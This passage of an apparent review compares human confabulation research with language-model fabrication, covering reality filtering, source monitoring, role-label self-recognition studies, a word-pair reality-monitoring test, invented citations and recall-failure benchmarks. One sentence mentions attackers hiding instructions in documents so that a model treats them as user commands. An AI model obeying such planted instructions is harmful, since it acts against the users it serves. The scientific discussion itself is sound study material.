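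Dividing false alarms by hits in each run, then subtracting the first run's result from the second's, is meant to remove the effects of a poor memory. In an invented example, patient A has a bad memory and says "yes" rather freely, with 15 hits and 6 false alarms in each run, and scores 6/15 − 6/15 = 0. Patient B also has 15 hits in each run, but false alarms rise from 3 to 12, giving a score of 12/15 − 3/15 = 0.6. Only B is confusing the runs, although A did worse in the first. Patient C makes 4 false alarms in each run, but hits fall from 20 to 10, perhaps from tiredness. C scores 4/10 − 4/20 = 0.2 without having become any more likely to mistake an old picture for a recent one. Because missed repeats alone can produce a moderate score, it helps to look at hits and false alarms separately.

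In 1999, Schnider and Ptak compared two explanations of spontaneous confabulation in an experiment with four runs, separated by 1, 5 and 30 minutes. In each run, patients had to detect 28 repeats and reject 52 items appearing for the first time in that run. If spontaneous confabulators store new information too weakly for it to compete with old memories, they should miss more repeats than other amnesic patients. If they fail to suppress old memories, their false alarms should rise from run to run.

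The second prediction was correct. Both groups of patients detected fewer repeats than healthy people, but did not differ from each other. The spontaneous confabulators' false alarms rose steeply, even after the 30-minute break, while the other amnesic patients made about as few as healthy people did. These results separate two of the stages at which an answer can go wrong. Both groups had trouble storing new pictures, but only the confabulators had trouble rejecting familiar but irrelevant ones.

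Two further findings make it less likely that the test measures an incidental weakness. Patients' scores on the second run were closely related to how well they answered 20 questions about the time, the place and their own situation, whereas scores on the first run were only moderately related. Schnider's group followed eight spontaneous confabulators over five years. Seven stopped confabulating, some within weeks and others after up to a year, and each also recovered on the second run. No other memory or executive test tracked recovery as reliably. The sample is small, and two abilities can recover together because they depend on neighbouring tissue. A general improvement in health is a less likely explanation, because it would have raised the other scores too.

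#### An early signal

In electrical recordings from healthy people, the brain's responses to new and repeated pictures in the first run diverge about 400 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appears, which Schnider takes to be the time of recognition. In the second run, pictures shown for the first time in that run, which confabulating patients wrongly accept, produce a distinct response earlier, at 200 to 300 milliseconds. He concludes that the filter sorts a memory into "now" or "not now" before the brain recognises exactly what the memory is.

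Schnider suggests that this signal comes from extinction, the process by which an animal stops responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. Monkeys with damage to the corresponding part of the orbitofrontal cortex keep responding to such cues, and many neurons in this area fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider hypothesizes that the human brain uses the same signal to label a memory as out of date. His patients' trouble with the face-and-disk task fits this hypothesis, as does an experiment in which healthy volunteers took a very hard version of the picture test. They made more false alarms after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

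According to the theory, the filter is automatic and takes little effort, and Schnider writes that healthy people perform the second run with no particular effort and about as fast as the first. However, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, found that their 19 healthy participants were about 30 milliseconds slower in the second run, a small but statistically reliable delay. The task was still easy, since participants rejected more than 96% of first appearances in that run. The filter may therefore be automatic but still take a little time.

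Liverani and colleagues were mainly testing the motivational theory, in which patients confabulate because the false memory is more pleasant than the truth. They mixed neutral pictures with pleasant ones and found that the early signal appeared equally for both. This is some evidence against a motivated filter, but weaker evidence about motivated patients, since a healthy person looking at a pleasant photograph has much less at stake than someone who has lost a job and a home life.

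#### A signal about the present

The filter is a form of monitoring, since it produces a signal about a memory that has already come up. Schnider contrasts it with "high-level monitoring", meaning conscious and effortful checking, but the broader definition does not require consciousness. The signal indicates only whether a memory belongs to the present, so an accurate memory can still fail that test. For example, the mother's memory of feeding her son was accurate, but it was from 30 years earlier.

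This limits how well the theory applies to the question about the Boardwalk club. Knowing what is true now would not help anyone reject "The Stone Roses" as the answer, because the question is about a past event. The closest equivalent of a failed reality filter in a language model, if there is one, would be naming a country's previous leader because the model learned the name before an election. The training data supports that answer, so it is out of date but not fabricated.

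There is also evidence of a second, broader early check. Gilboa and colleagues used a version of the picture test in which some new pictures only resembled old ones. When healthy people correctly notice a lookalike, their brains also produce a signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite electrical polarity to the reality-filtering signal. Schnider takes this to show that his filter is distinct from a check on a memory's content. The result might equally support his rivals, because the feeling of rightness would require roughly this kind of fast check on content. The two theories may describe different checks that happen at about the same time, with different patients losing one or the other.

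### A disturbed sense of past, present and future

Dalla Barba agrees with Schnider that confabulating patients misplace themselves in time, but describes the fault as a disorder of consciousness. He calls the affected capacity temporal consciousness, the awareness of something as part of one's own past, present or future. He distinguishes it from knowing consciousness, the awareness of impersonal facts, such as the order of past presidents.

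Dalla Barba and La Corte distinguish temporal consciousness, which normally deals with unique things, from knowing consciousness, which normally deals with general kinds. In their example, someone can think of a pen as the one they bought last week and will use this afternoon to sign a cheque, or simply as a pen, one of many. In confabulation, they argue, temporal consciousness still works but is directed at the wrong sort of object, so the patient experiences a habit or a repeated event as a single episode. A 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, asked how her illness had begun, said that she had had such a sore throat that she could not go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Her answer is a reasonable account of a childhood illness, recognisable as false only because of her age.

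The theory predicts that patients will confabulate about their past, their present situation and their future plans, but not about impersonal facts. Twenty patients with various kinds of brain damage confabulated about all three periods on Dalla Barba's test battery. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) reports the full pattern in one patient, TA, who developed lasting amnesia and confabulation after an aneurysm burst. TA confabulated about personal events, the current time and place, and the personal future, but not about general knowledge.

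TA's case fits the theory well, but it shows a difference in only one direction. Questions about general knowledge may be easier for an amnesic patient because people learn such facts repeatedly but live through each event only once. A patient with the opposite pattern, who confabulated about general facts but not personal events, would help exclude this explanation.

Schnider raised a different objection in 2003, that the theory came mainly from observation and nobody had proposed an experiment to test it. Dalla Barba's group has since run one. Paris Brain Institute's *Confabulators* (2014) reports that, in a recognition task, "confabulators mistake multiplicity for uniqueness". The result supports the claim about habits more directly than the larger claim about consciousness, since a person could confuse repeated events with single ones by simply misjudging how often something happened.

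Other attempts to test the role of time have given mixed results. Spontaneous confabulators are bad at judging how recently, or in what order, they saw things. But so are amnesic patients who do not confabulate and some patients with damage higher up in the frontal lobes who have no obvious memory problem. Schnider also found that his patients were poor at telling apart intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds. People with damage to the basal ganglia or the cerebellum have similar trouble with short intervals, but such damage does not make them confuse reality. Dalla Barba can reasonably reply that his theory is about personal time rather than clock time. He and La Corte point out that even patients who have lost all sense of a personal past still understand hours and years.

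The theories disagree most sharply about anatomy. In Dalla Barba's theory, temporal consciousness depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for forming memories. Patients who lose the hippocampus on both sides should be unable to confabulate, because they have no temporal consciousness left to malfunction. Dalla Barba and La Corte call it "uncontroversial" that such patients do not confabulate, and cite a review of 79 cases of confabulation, none with hippocampal damage, along with 28 other cases that the review did not cover. Schnider had disputed this two years earlier, writing that hippocampal damage in his patients is often absent but can also be "maximal", and that it does not protect against confabulation. The most common causes of confabulation tend to injure other parts of the brain, so the large number of patients without hippocampal damage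 cannot establish the anatomical claim. It would be refuted by a single well-documented patient who confabulated despite complete damage on both sides.

The two theories are otherwise hard to separate. Schnider regards his mechanism as compatible with Dalla Barba's account, and both predict that patients will treat old habits as current. If confabulation is a disorder of personal time, as both theories suggest, it should leave general knowledge largely intact, which matters for any comparison with language models.

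### Confabulation about general knowledge

When a model names the wrong band, it makes an error of general knowledge. The clinical cases described so far mostly concern patients' own lives, and both Schnider and Dalla Barba report that confabulating patients' general knowledge is usually sound. If it were always sound, confabulation would be a poor comparison for model fabrication, however similar the two look.

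*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) asked whether confabulation extends to general knowledge and, if so, whether a monitoring failure explains it. The study built on the trick question about Moses and the ark, which catches many healthy people. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, participants in the original demonstration fell for 52% of such questions, even though they knew the right answers and had been told that some questions might be distorted. They still fell for about 27% when the experimenters put the wrong name first and asked only whether the statement was true.

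The 2010 study had patients who confabulated, patients who did not, and healthy controls judge whether statements were true, including one in which Moses brought the animals onto the ark in pairs. A judgement of this kind needs little cue specification, because the statement supplies nearly everything the person needs in order to find the relevant fact. Most of the remaining work is checking. The researchers then varied how hard the check was. Some false statements used a name or word close in meaning to the correct one, as Moses is to Noah, and others used one with no relation to it. (An invented example of the second kind would be a statement that Napoleon brought the animals onto the ark.)

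All three groups accepted more false statements when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. Both groups of patients had more trouble than the controls rejecting these related words, so this difficulty is not specific to confabulation. But only the confabulating patients were unusually likely to accept statements with unrelated words.

The researchers explain this with a two-process model of monitoring. It fits Gilboa's account most naturally if a fast check normally rejects an absurd candidate such as Napoleon, while telling Moses from Noah takes a slower comparison of details. Many kinds of brain damage could then weaken the slower comparison, and confabulating patients would have lost the fast check as well.

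#### How far the result goes

A rise in acceptances could also come from answer control. A patient whose checking signal was perfectly good, but who had a lower threshold for agreeing, would accept more false statements of every kind. The way to tell the difference is to look at the true statements as well. Signal detection theory measures how well a person separates true from false as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

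where H is the share of true statements the person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a healthy person accepts 90% of true statements and 5% of unrelated false ones, which gives a d′ of 2.9. A patient accepts 20% of the unrelated false ones. If only the threshold has moved, d′ is still 2.9, and the patient should now accept about 98% of the true statements. If the patient still accepts 90% of them, d′ has fallen to 2.1 and the signal itself is worse. The higher acceptance of unrelated words does not by itself decide between these.

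Encoding is a second possible confound. Controls fail to notice that Moses is wrong even though they know about Noah, but a patient with brain damage may have lost the story of the ark altogether. This matters less for unrelated words, because a person needs only a vague idea of the story to rule out Napoleon. That is one reason the result for unrelated words is more informative than the result for related ones.

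The study also measured whether patients accept false statements made by someone else, whereas confabulating patients, like fabricating models, produce the statements themselves. The experimenters removed most of the need to specify a retrieval cue so that they could study monitoring alone. They could therefore show that these patients' monitoring fails for general knowledge, but not that their retrieval is intact. Failures of both might contribute to confabulation in everyday recall.

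TA did not confabulate about general knowledge at all, perhaps because direct questions are easier than misleading statements. Someone asked who built the ark will usually retrieve Noah, and a good answer needs little checking. A misleading statement supplies the wrong name, so the person must check it to answer correctly. A patient with sound knowledge but impaired checking could then do well on TA's questions and badly on statements about Moses. Another possibility is that TA and the patients in the 2010 study had different disorders. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2018 review of lesion studies, links confabulation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, which includes Schnider's orbitofrontal area), especially its rearmost part, while TA's aneurysm was on the right internal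 carotid artery. Testing the same patients with both direct questions and misleading statements would help to decide between these explanations.

The strategic account explains the result most easily. Neither an out-of-date memory nor a disturbed personal past explains why someone would accept a false statement about the ark. The result does little to undermine Schnider's theory, because he limits it to patients who act on their confabulations and has never offered it as an account of errors about facts. The result counts more heavily against the claim that confabulation spares general knowledge, and the historical errors that Moscovitch and Melo found also count against that claim.

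The study supports a narrower parallel with language models than the word "confabulation" suggests. Some brain-damaged patients do poorly at rejecting false general statements even when the statement itself supplies the cue, which is a monitoring failure or possibly a lowered threshold. Anyone can give a model the same pair of tasks by asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club and, separately, whether it is true that The Stone Roses did. A model that gives the wrong name in the first task and rejects it in the second has at least some of the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it to its own answer.

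## Mistaking the source of information, in people and in models

Another way to catch a wrong answer is to ask where it came from. Someone about to name The Stone Roses as the band at the Boardwalk club might remember reading it in a music magazine, or might realise that they guessed it a minute ago and have been repeating it since. Psychologists call this judgement source monitoring, or reality monitoring when the person is deciding whether they perceived something or only thought or imagined it.

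### The source-monitoring framework

Johnson and Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring in 1981, and in 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended it to every kind of source. Their central claim is that memories aren't labeled with their source, so people have to infer it from what a memory contains. As Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and a clearer time and place. Memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of mental work, such as the effort of forming an image. These are only averages, and the memory of a vivid dream can be more detailed than the memory of an uneventful afternoon.

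People usually judge the source of information quickly and only sometimes check it more slowly, as in Gilboa's account of checking. How carefully they check depends partly on how serious a mistake would be for them.

People who hear a list of words such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", which was not on the list. They presumably thought of needles while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. On this account, false memories need no special mechanism, because the same inference that usually identifies a memory's source correctly sometimes gets it wrong.

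The framework predicts that people will make more errors when imagined things resemble perceived ones. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, tested this with 45 healthy volunteers and familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". The volunteers either received the whole pair or had to imagine the second word. Later, given the first word, they said whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or never encountered the pair. Inner speech is more like a voice than like print, so they should have made more errors on pairs they heard than on pairs they saw. They did, but only for the words they had imagined.

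The volunteers also mistook their own words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. Weak memories don't explain this, because they recognised pairs they had completed themselves better than pairs they had perceived (90% against 83%). Perhaps people expect to remember their own mental effort, so they attribute anything they remember without a trace of that effort to the outside world.

### Source errors in confabulating patients

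Garrison and colleagues describe two ways in which poor source monitoring could produce confabulation. A patient might imagine something and mistake it for a real event, which would explain fantastic confabulations like the helicopter full of soldiers. Or a real memory might return with too little information about its source, and the patient might attach it to the present. The second way fits the woman who packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy. Schnider's reality filter would then be a kind of source monitoring that deals with time.

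Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010), in *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring*, questioned whether spontaneous confabulation is specifically a confusion about time. They studied three patients with aneurysms of the anterior communicating artery. On a test of memory for time, the patients showed no sign of old memories intruding into the present. On a second test, the confabulating patients tended to identify imagined events as real, while non-confabulating patients with the same kind of aneurysm did not. Turner and colleagues concluded that source monitoring as a whole is impaired. Three patients are too few to overturn Schnider's results, which came from several groups. But confusion about time cannot explain why someone would mistake an imagined event for a real one, so his theory probably does not cover every spontaneous confabulator.

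The framework attributes source errors mostly to monitoring, but they can also begin at encoding. If a person was distracted when something happened, the memory may never have included the details that would identify its source, and even a careful check will then have little evidence to use.

### What a model has to go on

For a language model, the question of source divides into three, and the model has very different information available for each.

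- **Did this come from the user or from the model?** Chat software puts a marker before each message to show whether the user, the model or the developer wrote it. The model therefore has an explicit label, which human memory lacks.
- **Did this come from a supplied document or from training?** The document's words are part of the conversation, so the model can compare an answer with them. Nothing comparable exists for what it learned in training.
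- **Which training text did this come from?** Training adjusts the parameters and does not keep the text. Unless the text itself named its source, as when many web pages quote a line together with its author, the model has very little to infer from.

A model has better information than a person does about who wrote what in the current conversation, but it usually has worse information about where it learned a fact.

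### Telling the model's words from the user's

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models use the label. They placed each of 150 short texts in a message marked as the model's, the user's or the system's (the developer's instructions). The wording stayed the same, so only the label and any formatting that came with it could indicate the source. They tested 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

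At each layer they measured how far apart the hidden states for the three versions were. Writing A for the version marked as the model's own (the "assistant"), U for user and S for system, they calculated

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

where D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and so on. A low R_A means that the user and system versions are close together while the model's own version stands apart. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other two roles, and counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if R_A was the lowest of the three for at least 80% of the test texts. By this standard, 13 of the 25 models marked their own messages somewhere beyond the first third of their layers.

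They then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models recognised their own messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages marked as its own and at most 0.07 for the others. All seven were among the 13 that carried the internal mark. If marking and recognition were unrelated, this would happen about 4 times in 1,000. The other six carried information about the source that did not show up in their answers.

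To find out whether the mark causes recognition, Li and colleagues edited it, using six of the seven models. At each layer they found the eight directions in which a model's own message differed most from the same text marked as the user's, and changed the hidden state x to

x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

where B holds the eight directions and y is the hidden state for the same text under the other label. The edit swaps those eight coordinates and leaves everything else alone. When a model's own message received the user's coordinates, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in every model. The reverse edit made models claim the user's messages, but its strength varied widely, closing between 9% and 126% of the original gap. Edits to random directions had much less effect, and the models could still report the last number in the message, so the edits had not simply damaged their reading of it.

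The models also played a number-guessing game in which whoever wrote a certain message set the number. In the five set-ups where the game worked, the same edits shifted the models towards the role the theory predicted, without the models being asked who wrote the message. This is good evidence that the mark does more than help models answer that question.

Some of what looks like self-recognition may be sensitivity to layout. The software adds an empty reasoning block to Qwen3.8-27B's own messages, and removing it lowered the rate of "you" from 79% to 10%. With reasoning switched on, the model still identified 63% of its own messages as its own, so formatting does not explain the whole result. Of the 25 models, 12 showed neither the mark nor recognition, although the label was in the text. Attackers can exploit this kind of confusion by hiding instructions in a document in the hope that the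 model will follow them as if they came from the user.

#### Recognition without a label

A harder version of the task removes the label. *AwarenessBench* (2026) gives a model pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by the model, and tests whether it can identify its own from regularities in the writing. This is closer to recognising one's own style in a forgotten letter than to source memory. Scores on such tests can be misleading. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written a given text, and always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found above-chance recognition, while in another the models chose whichever answer seemed best.

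That paper's own experiments suggest that models can use a cue closer to the "traces of mental work" in the human framework. The experimenters inserted words that a model had not chosen into its reply. Models could to some extent distinguish these words from the ones they had intended, apparently by checking the text against their earlier internal states. If so, models have a limited record of what they produced, separate from the label on the message.

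### A word-pair test of six models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted the human word-pair test for six open models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The words came from the same sort of lists that lead people to remember "needle". On each trial, the model received a first word and either a second word to copy or a blank to fill with its own word. It then labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

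In the first experiment, the models judged each word's source either in the same reply or two messages later. All six identified their own words with 100% accuracy, but they only had to notice the blank, and a model that answered "internal" every time would get the same score. Accuracy on supplied words is therefore more informative, and it ranged from 47.9% for the smallest Gemma model in one condition to 100% for some of the larger models.

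#### Misread words

Many of the errors on supplied words started before the source judgement, when the model miscopied the word. Suppose a model receives "thread" and "needle" but writes "thread" and "cloth". If it then labels the second word as its own, the scoring counts this as an error, although the label is arguably correct because the model did produce "cloth".

In the first experiment, misreading was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgement, but the smallest Gemma model could do well on one task and badly on the other. When it did every step in a single reply, it misread 63.2% of the supplied words, yet it gave the right source for all 53 that it copied correctly. When the researchers spread the steps over four messages, it misread only 10.4%, but it gave the right source for just 53.5% of the words it copied correctly, barely better than chance.

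#### After a delay

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before any source questions. They were then given only the first word of each pair and had to identify whether the second had been supplied or was their own. Over 4,800 runs, average accuracy was 66.4% for supplied words and 47.6% for the models' own words, compared with 50% for guessing. Misreading no longer explained most of the errors. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 67.9% of those they had misread.

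The "delay" was quite different from a delay for a person because the earlier messages stayed in the conversation. A model that went back to the right line would have found either a word or a blank. The researchers left the maximum conversation length at the software's default, so the earliest pairs could have dropped out if a run exceeded it. But for the most part, the models seem to have failed to find or use information that was still in the conversation, which is closer to a retrieval failure than to forgetting.

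The models could not have told the two kinds of second word apart from the label on each message alone, because they had copied out the supplied words and so both kinds appeared in their own messages. To answer correctly, a model had to connect the word to the user's earlier message and check whether that message had contained a blank.

Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for supplied words using the human framework, in which perceived items carry richer detail. A simpler explanation is that most of the models were biased towards answering "external". In runs without feedback, they gave that answer for 76.3% of supplied words but also for 61.5% of their own. One version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Most models had a d′, which measures how well someone separates two categories, of about zero. The exception was Llama 3.3,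 with a d′ of 2.0 on the shorter list and 1.6 on the longer one. The human volunteers were also biased towards "perceived", but they could tell the two sources apart.

#### What feedback changed

In half the runs, each trial began with a note on whether the previous answer had been right. During the test phase, the note also gave the correct source. The averages changed as follows.

| | Supplied words | Model's own words | Both together |
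|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The last column follows from the other two, because each run had equal numbers of both kinds of word. On average, feedback made the models more likely to answer "internal", which raised accuracy on their own words and lowered it on supplied ones by about the same amount, so they got no better at telling the sources apart. This looks like a shift in threshold, which would make sense. Models that over-used "external" made most of their mistakes on their own words, so most of their corrections pointed towards "internal". The notes also didn't explain why an answer was wrong, so they offered little help in finding better evidence.

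Ranjan and colleagues think feedback did more than move a threshold, and for some models they are clearly right. Llama 3.3 improved on the shorter list, with d′ rising from 2.0 to 2.3. The smallest Gemma model's d′ fell to −0.95, which means it systematically gave the reverse of the right answer. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that it overreacted to being told it was wrong, but they did not examine hidden states, so the cause remains open. Feedback also multiplied the odds of misreading a supplied word by about 3.7, possibly because the notes made the conversations longer and more cluttered.

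In the second experiment, the models' average confidence in right and wrong judgements differed by only 0.001 points on a six-point scale. With feedback on the shorter list, Llama 3.3's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 34% of the time, worse than chance, even though its accuracy improved. This figure overstates the problem because it partly reflects different levels of confidence for the two sources. For supplied words alone, the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with feedback than without it.

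The study tested six models from two families with one style of prompt, and newer models might do better. It suggests that performance depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token, not on its total size. The evidence for this is mainly that Llama 4, which uses only part of its network for each token, did poorly. Li and colleagues used a different test on 25 models and found no such pattern. Marking and recognition were almost unrelated to the number of parameters in use (rank correlation 0.09) and modestly related to the total number (0.42).

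### Supplied documents and training

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Suppose the document is a history of the Boardwalk club that never mentions which famous band played there first, and the model replies, "According to the document, it was Oasis." The model has named the right band but wrongly attributed the answer to the document. A benchmark that scores only the name would miss this error, and a reader who trusts the document would have no reason to suspect it.

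The opposite error happens when what a model learned in training overrides what it has just been given. The misread words in the study by Ranjan and colleagues may be a small example of this, since the model replaced a supplied word with one of its own. In the first experiment, models misread slightly fewer words when the words in a pair were closely related, presumably because the supplied word was close to what the model would have produced anyway. In people, closely related words instead encourage false memories like "needle". The effect in models was small, though, and copying a single word is very different from answering a question from a document.

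Bernecker's criterion of causal dependence gives a simple test of where such an answer came from. If an experimenter replaces "Oasis" in the document with another band and the model still says "Oasis", the answer probably came from training. To test source monitoring, the experimenter would also need to ask the model where it got its answer and compare the reply with the result of the swap. When the document and the training text agree, either might have been enough to produce the answer, and the question of which one did may have no single correct answer.

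### Training texts and invented citations

The same problem is worse for training texts. A model may have been trained on hundreds of web pages containing the Boardwalk fact, each of which changed its parameters slightly. People are often in a similar position, since few adults could say where they learned the capital of France. Johnson and Mitchell note that when a memory lacks details of time and place, people may attribute it to general knowledge. It would be reasonable for a model to do the same.

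Developers who have kept the training text can search it for passages that match an answer. A match shows only that the model could have learned the answer there. The equivalent of swapping the band in the document would be to retrain the model without the passage. Retraining is expensive, and the answer might not change if other pages contain the same fact.

Models often name a source anyway. Berberette and colleagues give an example of source amnesia, which in people means remembering a fact but forgetting where they learned it. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead organic matter) and then to cite a source for its description. The model cited a paper that does not exist and gave a summary of it.

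The comparison partly works, because the model produced a description it could not trace. But a person with source amnesia had a source and forgot it, whereas the model's description may never have come from a single source. The model also can't have confused the real source with the paper it named, because that paper does not exist. "Source error" fits better when the model cites a real textbook for a claim that appears only in a different one. It also fits another example from Berberette and colleagues, in which a hypothetical model mixes details from fiction into a medical answer, because those details have a source, though an unsuitable one.

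Invented citations are closer to a failure of reality monitoring. The model composed a plausible title and presented it as something that already existed, much as people who have thought of "needle" report having heard it. This description assumes that the model judged where the title came from, which it may not have done. As with the Boardwalk question, one could ask the same model separately whether the paper exists. A "no" would show that it had relevant information it did not use, but a "yes" would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack any signal that the paper is invented or might tend to agree that papers exist. Including the titles of real papers would help to separate these explanations, as true statements do in the Moses test.

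## How a model recalls a fact and how recall fails

A model that names The Stone Roses may lack the right answer, or it may have stored the answer but failed to retrieve it. To tell which, researchers need some idea of what happens inside a model when recall works, and a test that distinguishes stored facts from missing ones.

### Three steps to a correct answer

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then updates each position separately. The model picks its next token from the hidden state at the last position, so any information in the question about the Boardwalk club has to reach that position through attention.

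In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues used this to trace recall in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they took about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". In this example, Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute. They describe recall as three steps.

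1. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues translated these hidden states into words, the state for "Iron Man" gave "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark", among others.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pick one attribute out of the enriched subject and writes it to the last position.

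Geva and colleagues tested this by disabling parts of the model. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so they concluded that the last position takes in the relation before it extracts the answer. In GPT-2, disabling the early feed-forward updates removed about 88% of the subject-related words in the subject's hidden state. Extraction, the third step, also matters, because the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th among the words in that hidden state before attention moved it to first place. They saw attention do this for 68% of the statements in GPT-2, so the model probably produced the other answers in a different way.

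The study covers only correct answers from small, old models, so how recall fails has to be inferred. A model might fail to add "Oasis" to its hidden state for the Boardwalk club, or it might add the name and then extract something else. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) suggests a possible source of that wrong answer. Some attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention sublayer, respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. Given a question whose answer is a band, such heads would raise the scores of many bands. This explains why wrong answers of the right type appear among a model's top candidates, and one of them could score highest if the subject contributes too little. Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that the subject affects these heads more in larger models.

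### A test for stored facts

Nobody outside the companies that build the strongest models can inspect them this way, so Calderon and colleagues built a test, WikiProfile, that needs only a model's answers. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. They gave it to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking (extra text a model writes for itself before it answers). Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the more than four million answers.

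The grade for a question q is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model encodes a fact f if it passes at least one of two encoding tasks, and knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions:

encodes f: ∃ q ∈ E_f such that g(q) > 0.5

knows f: ∀ q ∈ Q_f, g(q) > 0.5

The two encoding tasks imitate training, and the model does both without thinking. One example uses the fact that bassist Bobby Paterson helped three former members of the band Friends Again form another band, Love and Money. In the first task, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the second, it receives the same text with a question at the end.

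The model is given the knowledge questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the name that comes later in the text (who was the bassist?), and two reversed questions ask for the name that comes earlier (which band did Bobby Paterson form with these musicians?). In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other sounds more natural.

Together, the tests sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models, according to Calderon and colleagues.

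| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encodes nor knows the fact | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure: encodes it but does not know it, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall: encodes it and knows it without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking: encodes it but knows it only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
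| Inference without encoding: does not encode it but knows it with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. In the Gemma family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. As models grew, a larger share of their errors involved facts they had stored.

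The two definitions exaggerate the gap, however, because a single success counts as encoding, while a single failure rules out knowing. A model that passed each question with probability 0.9, independently and whatever the context, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, close to GPT-5's results. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which ask for the same name as the encoding tasks. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded. Without the passage, it therefore failed to recall about one encoded fact in six. That is still a substantial recall problem, but about half the size of the headline figure.

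### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models encode most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier studies also found that models do badly on obscure facts, but researchers usually blamed limited capacity.

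This is right about where most of the errors come from, but it is less clear that rarity affects recall more than encoding, because encoding rates near 100% have little room to differ. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode rare facts eleven times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but failed to recall them only 2.4 times as often (36.7% against 15.4%). Rarity seems to harm both, but encoding failures are now so uncommon in the strongest models that they add little to the total.

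Even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia pages. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to include it in training data, and they warn that their results may not hold for other sources. A fact that appeared once in a local newspaper could easily be missing.

### Reversed questions

A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The Boardwalk question is an example if the model learned the fact from a sentence about Oasis. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and the reversed ones for 74%. For 40–50% of the facts that the larger models did not know, they failed only the reversed questions.

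When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about as hard for the other four. The researchers infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

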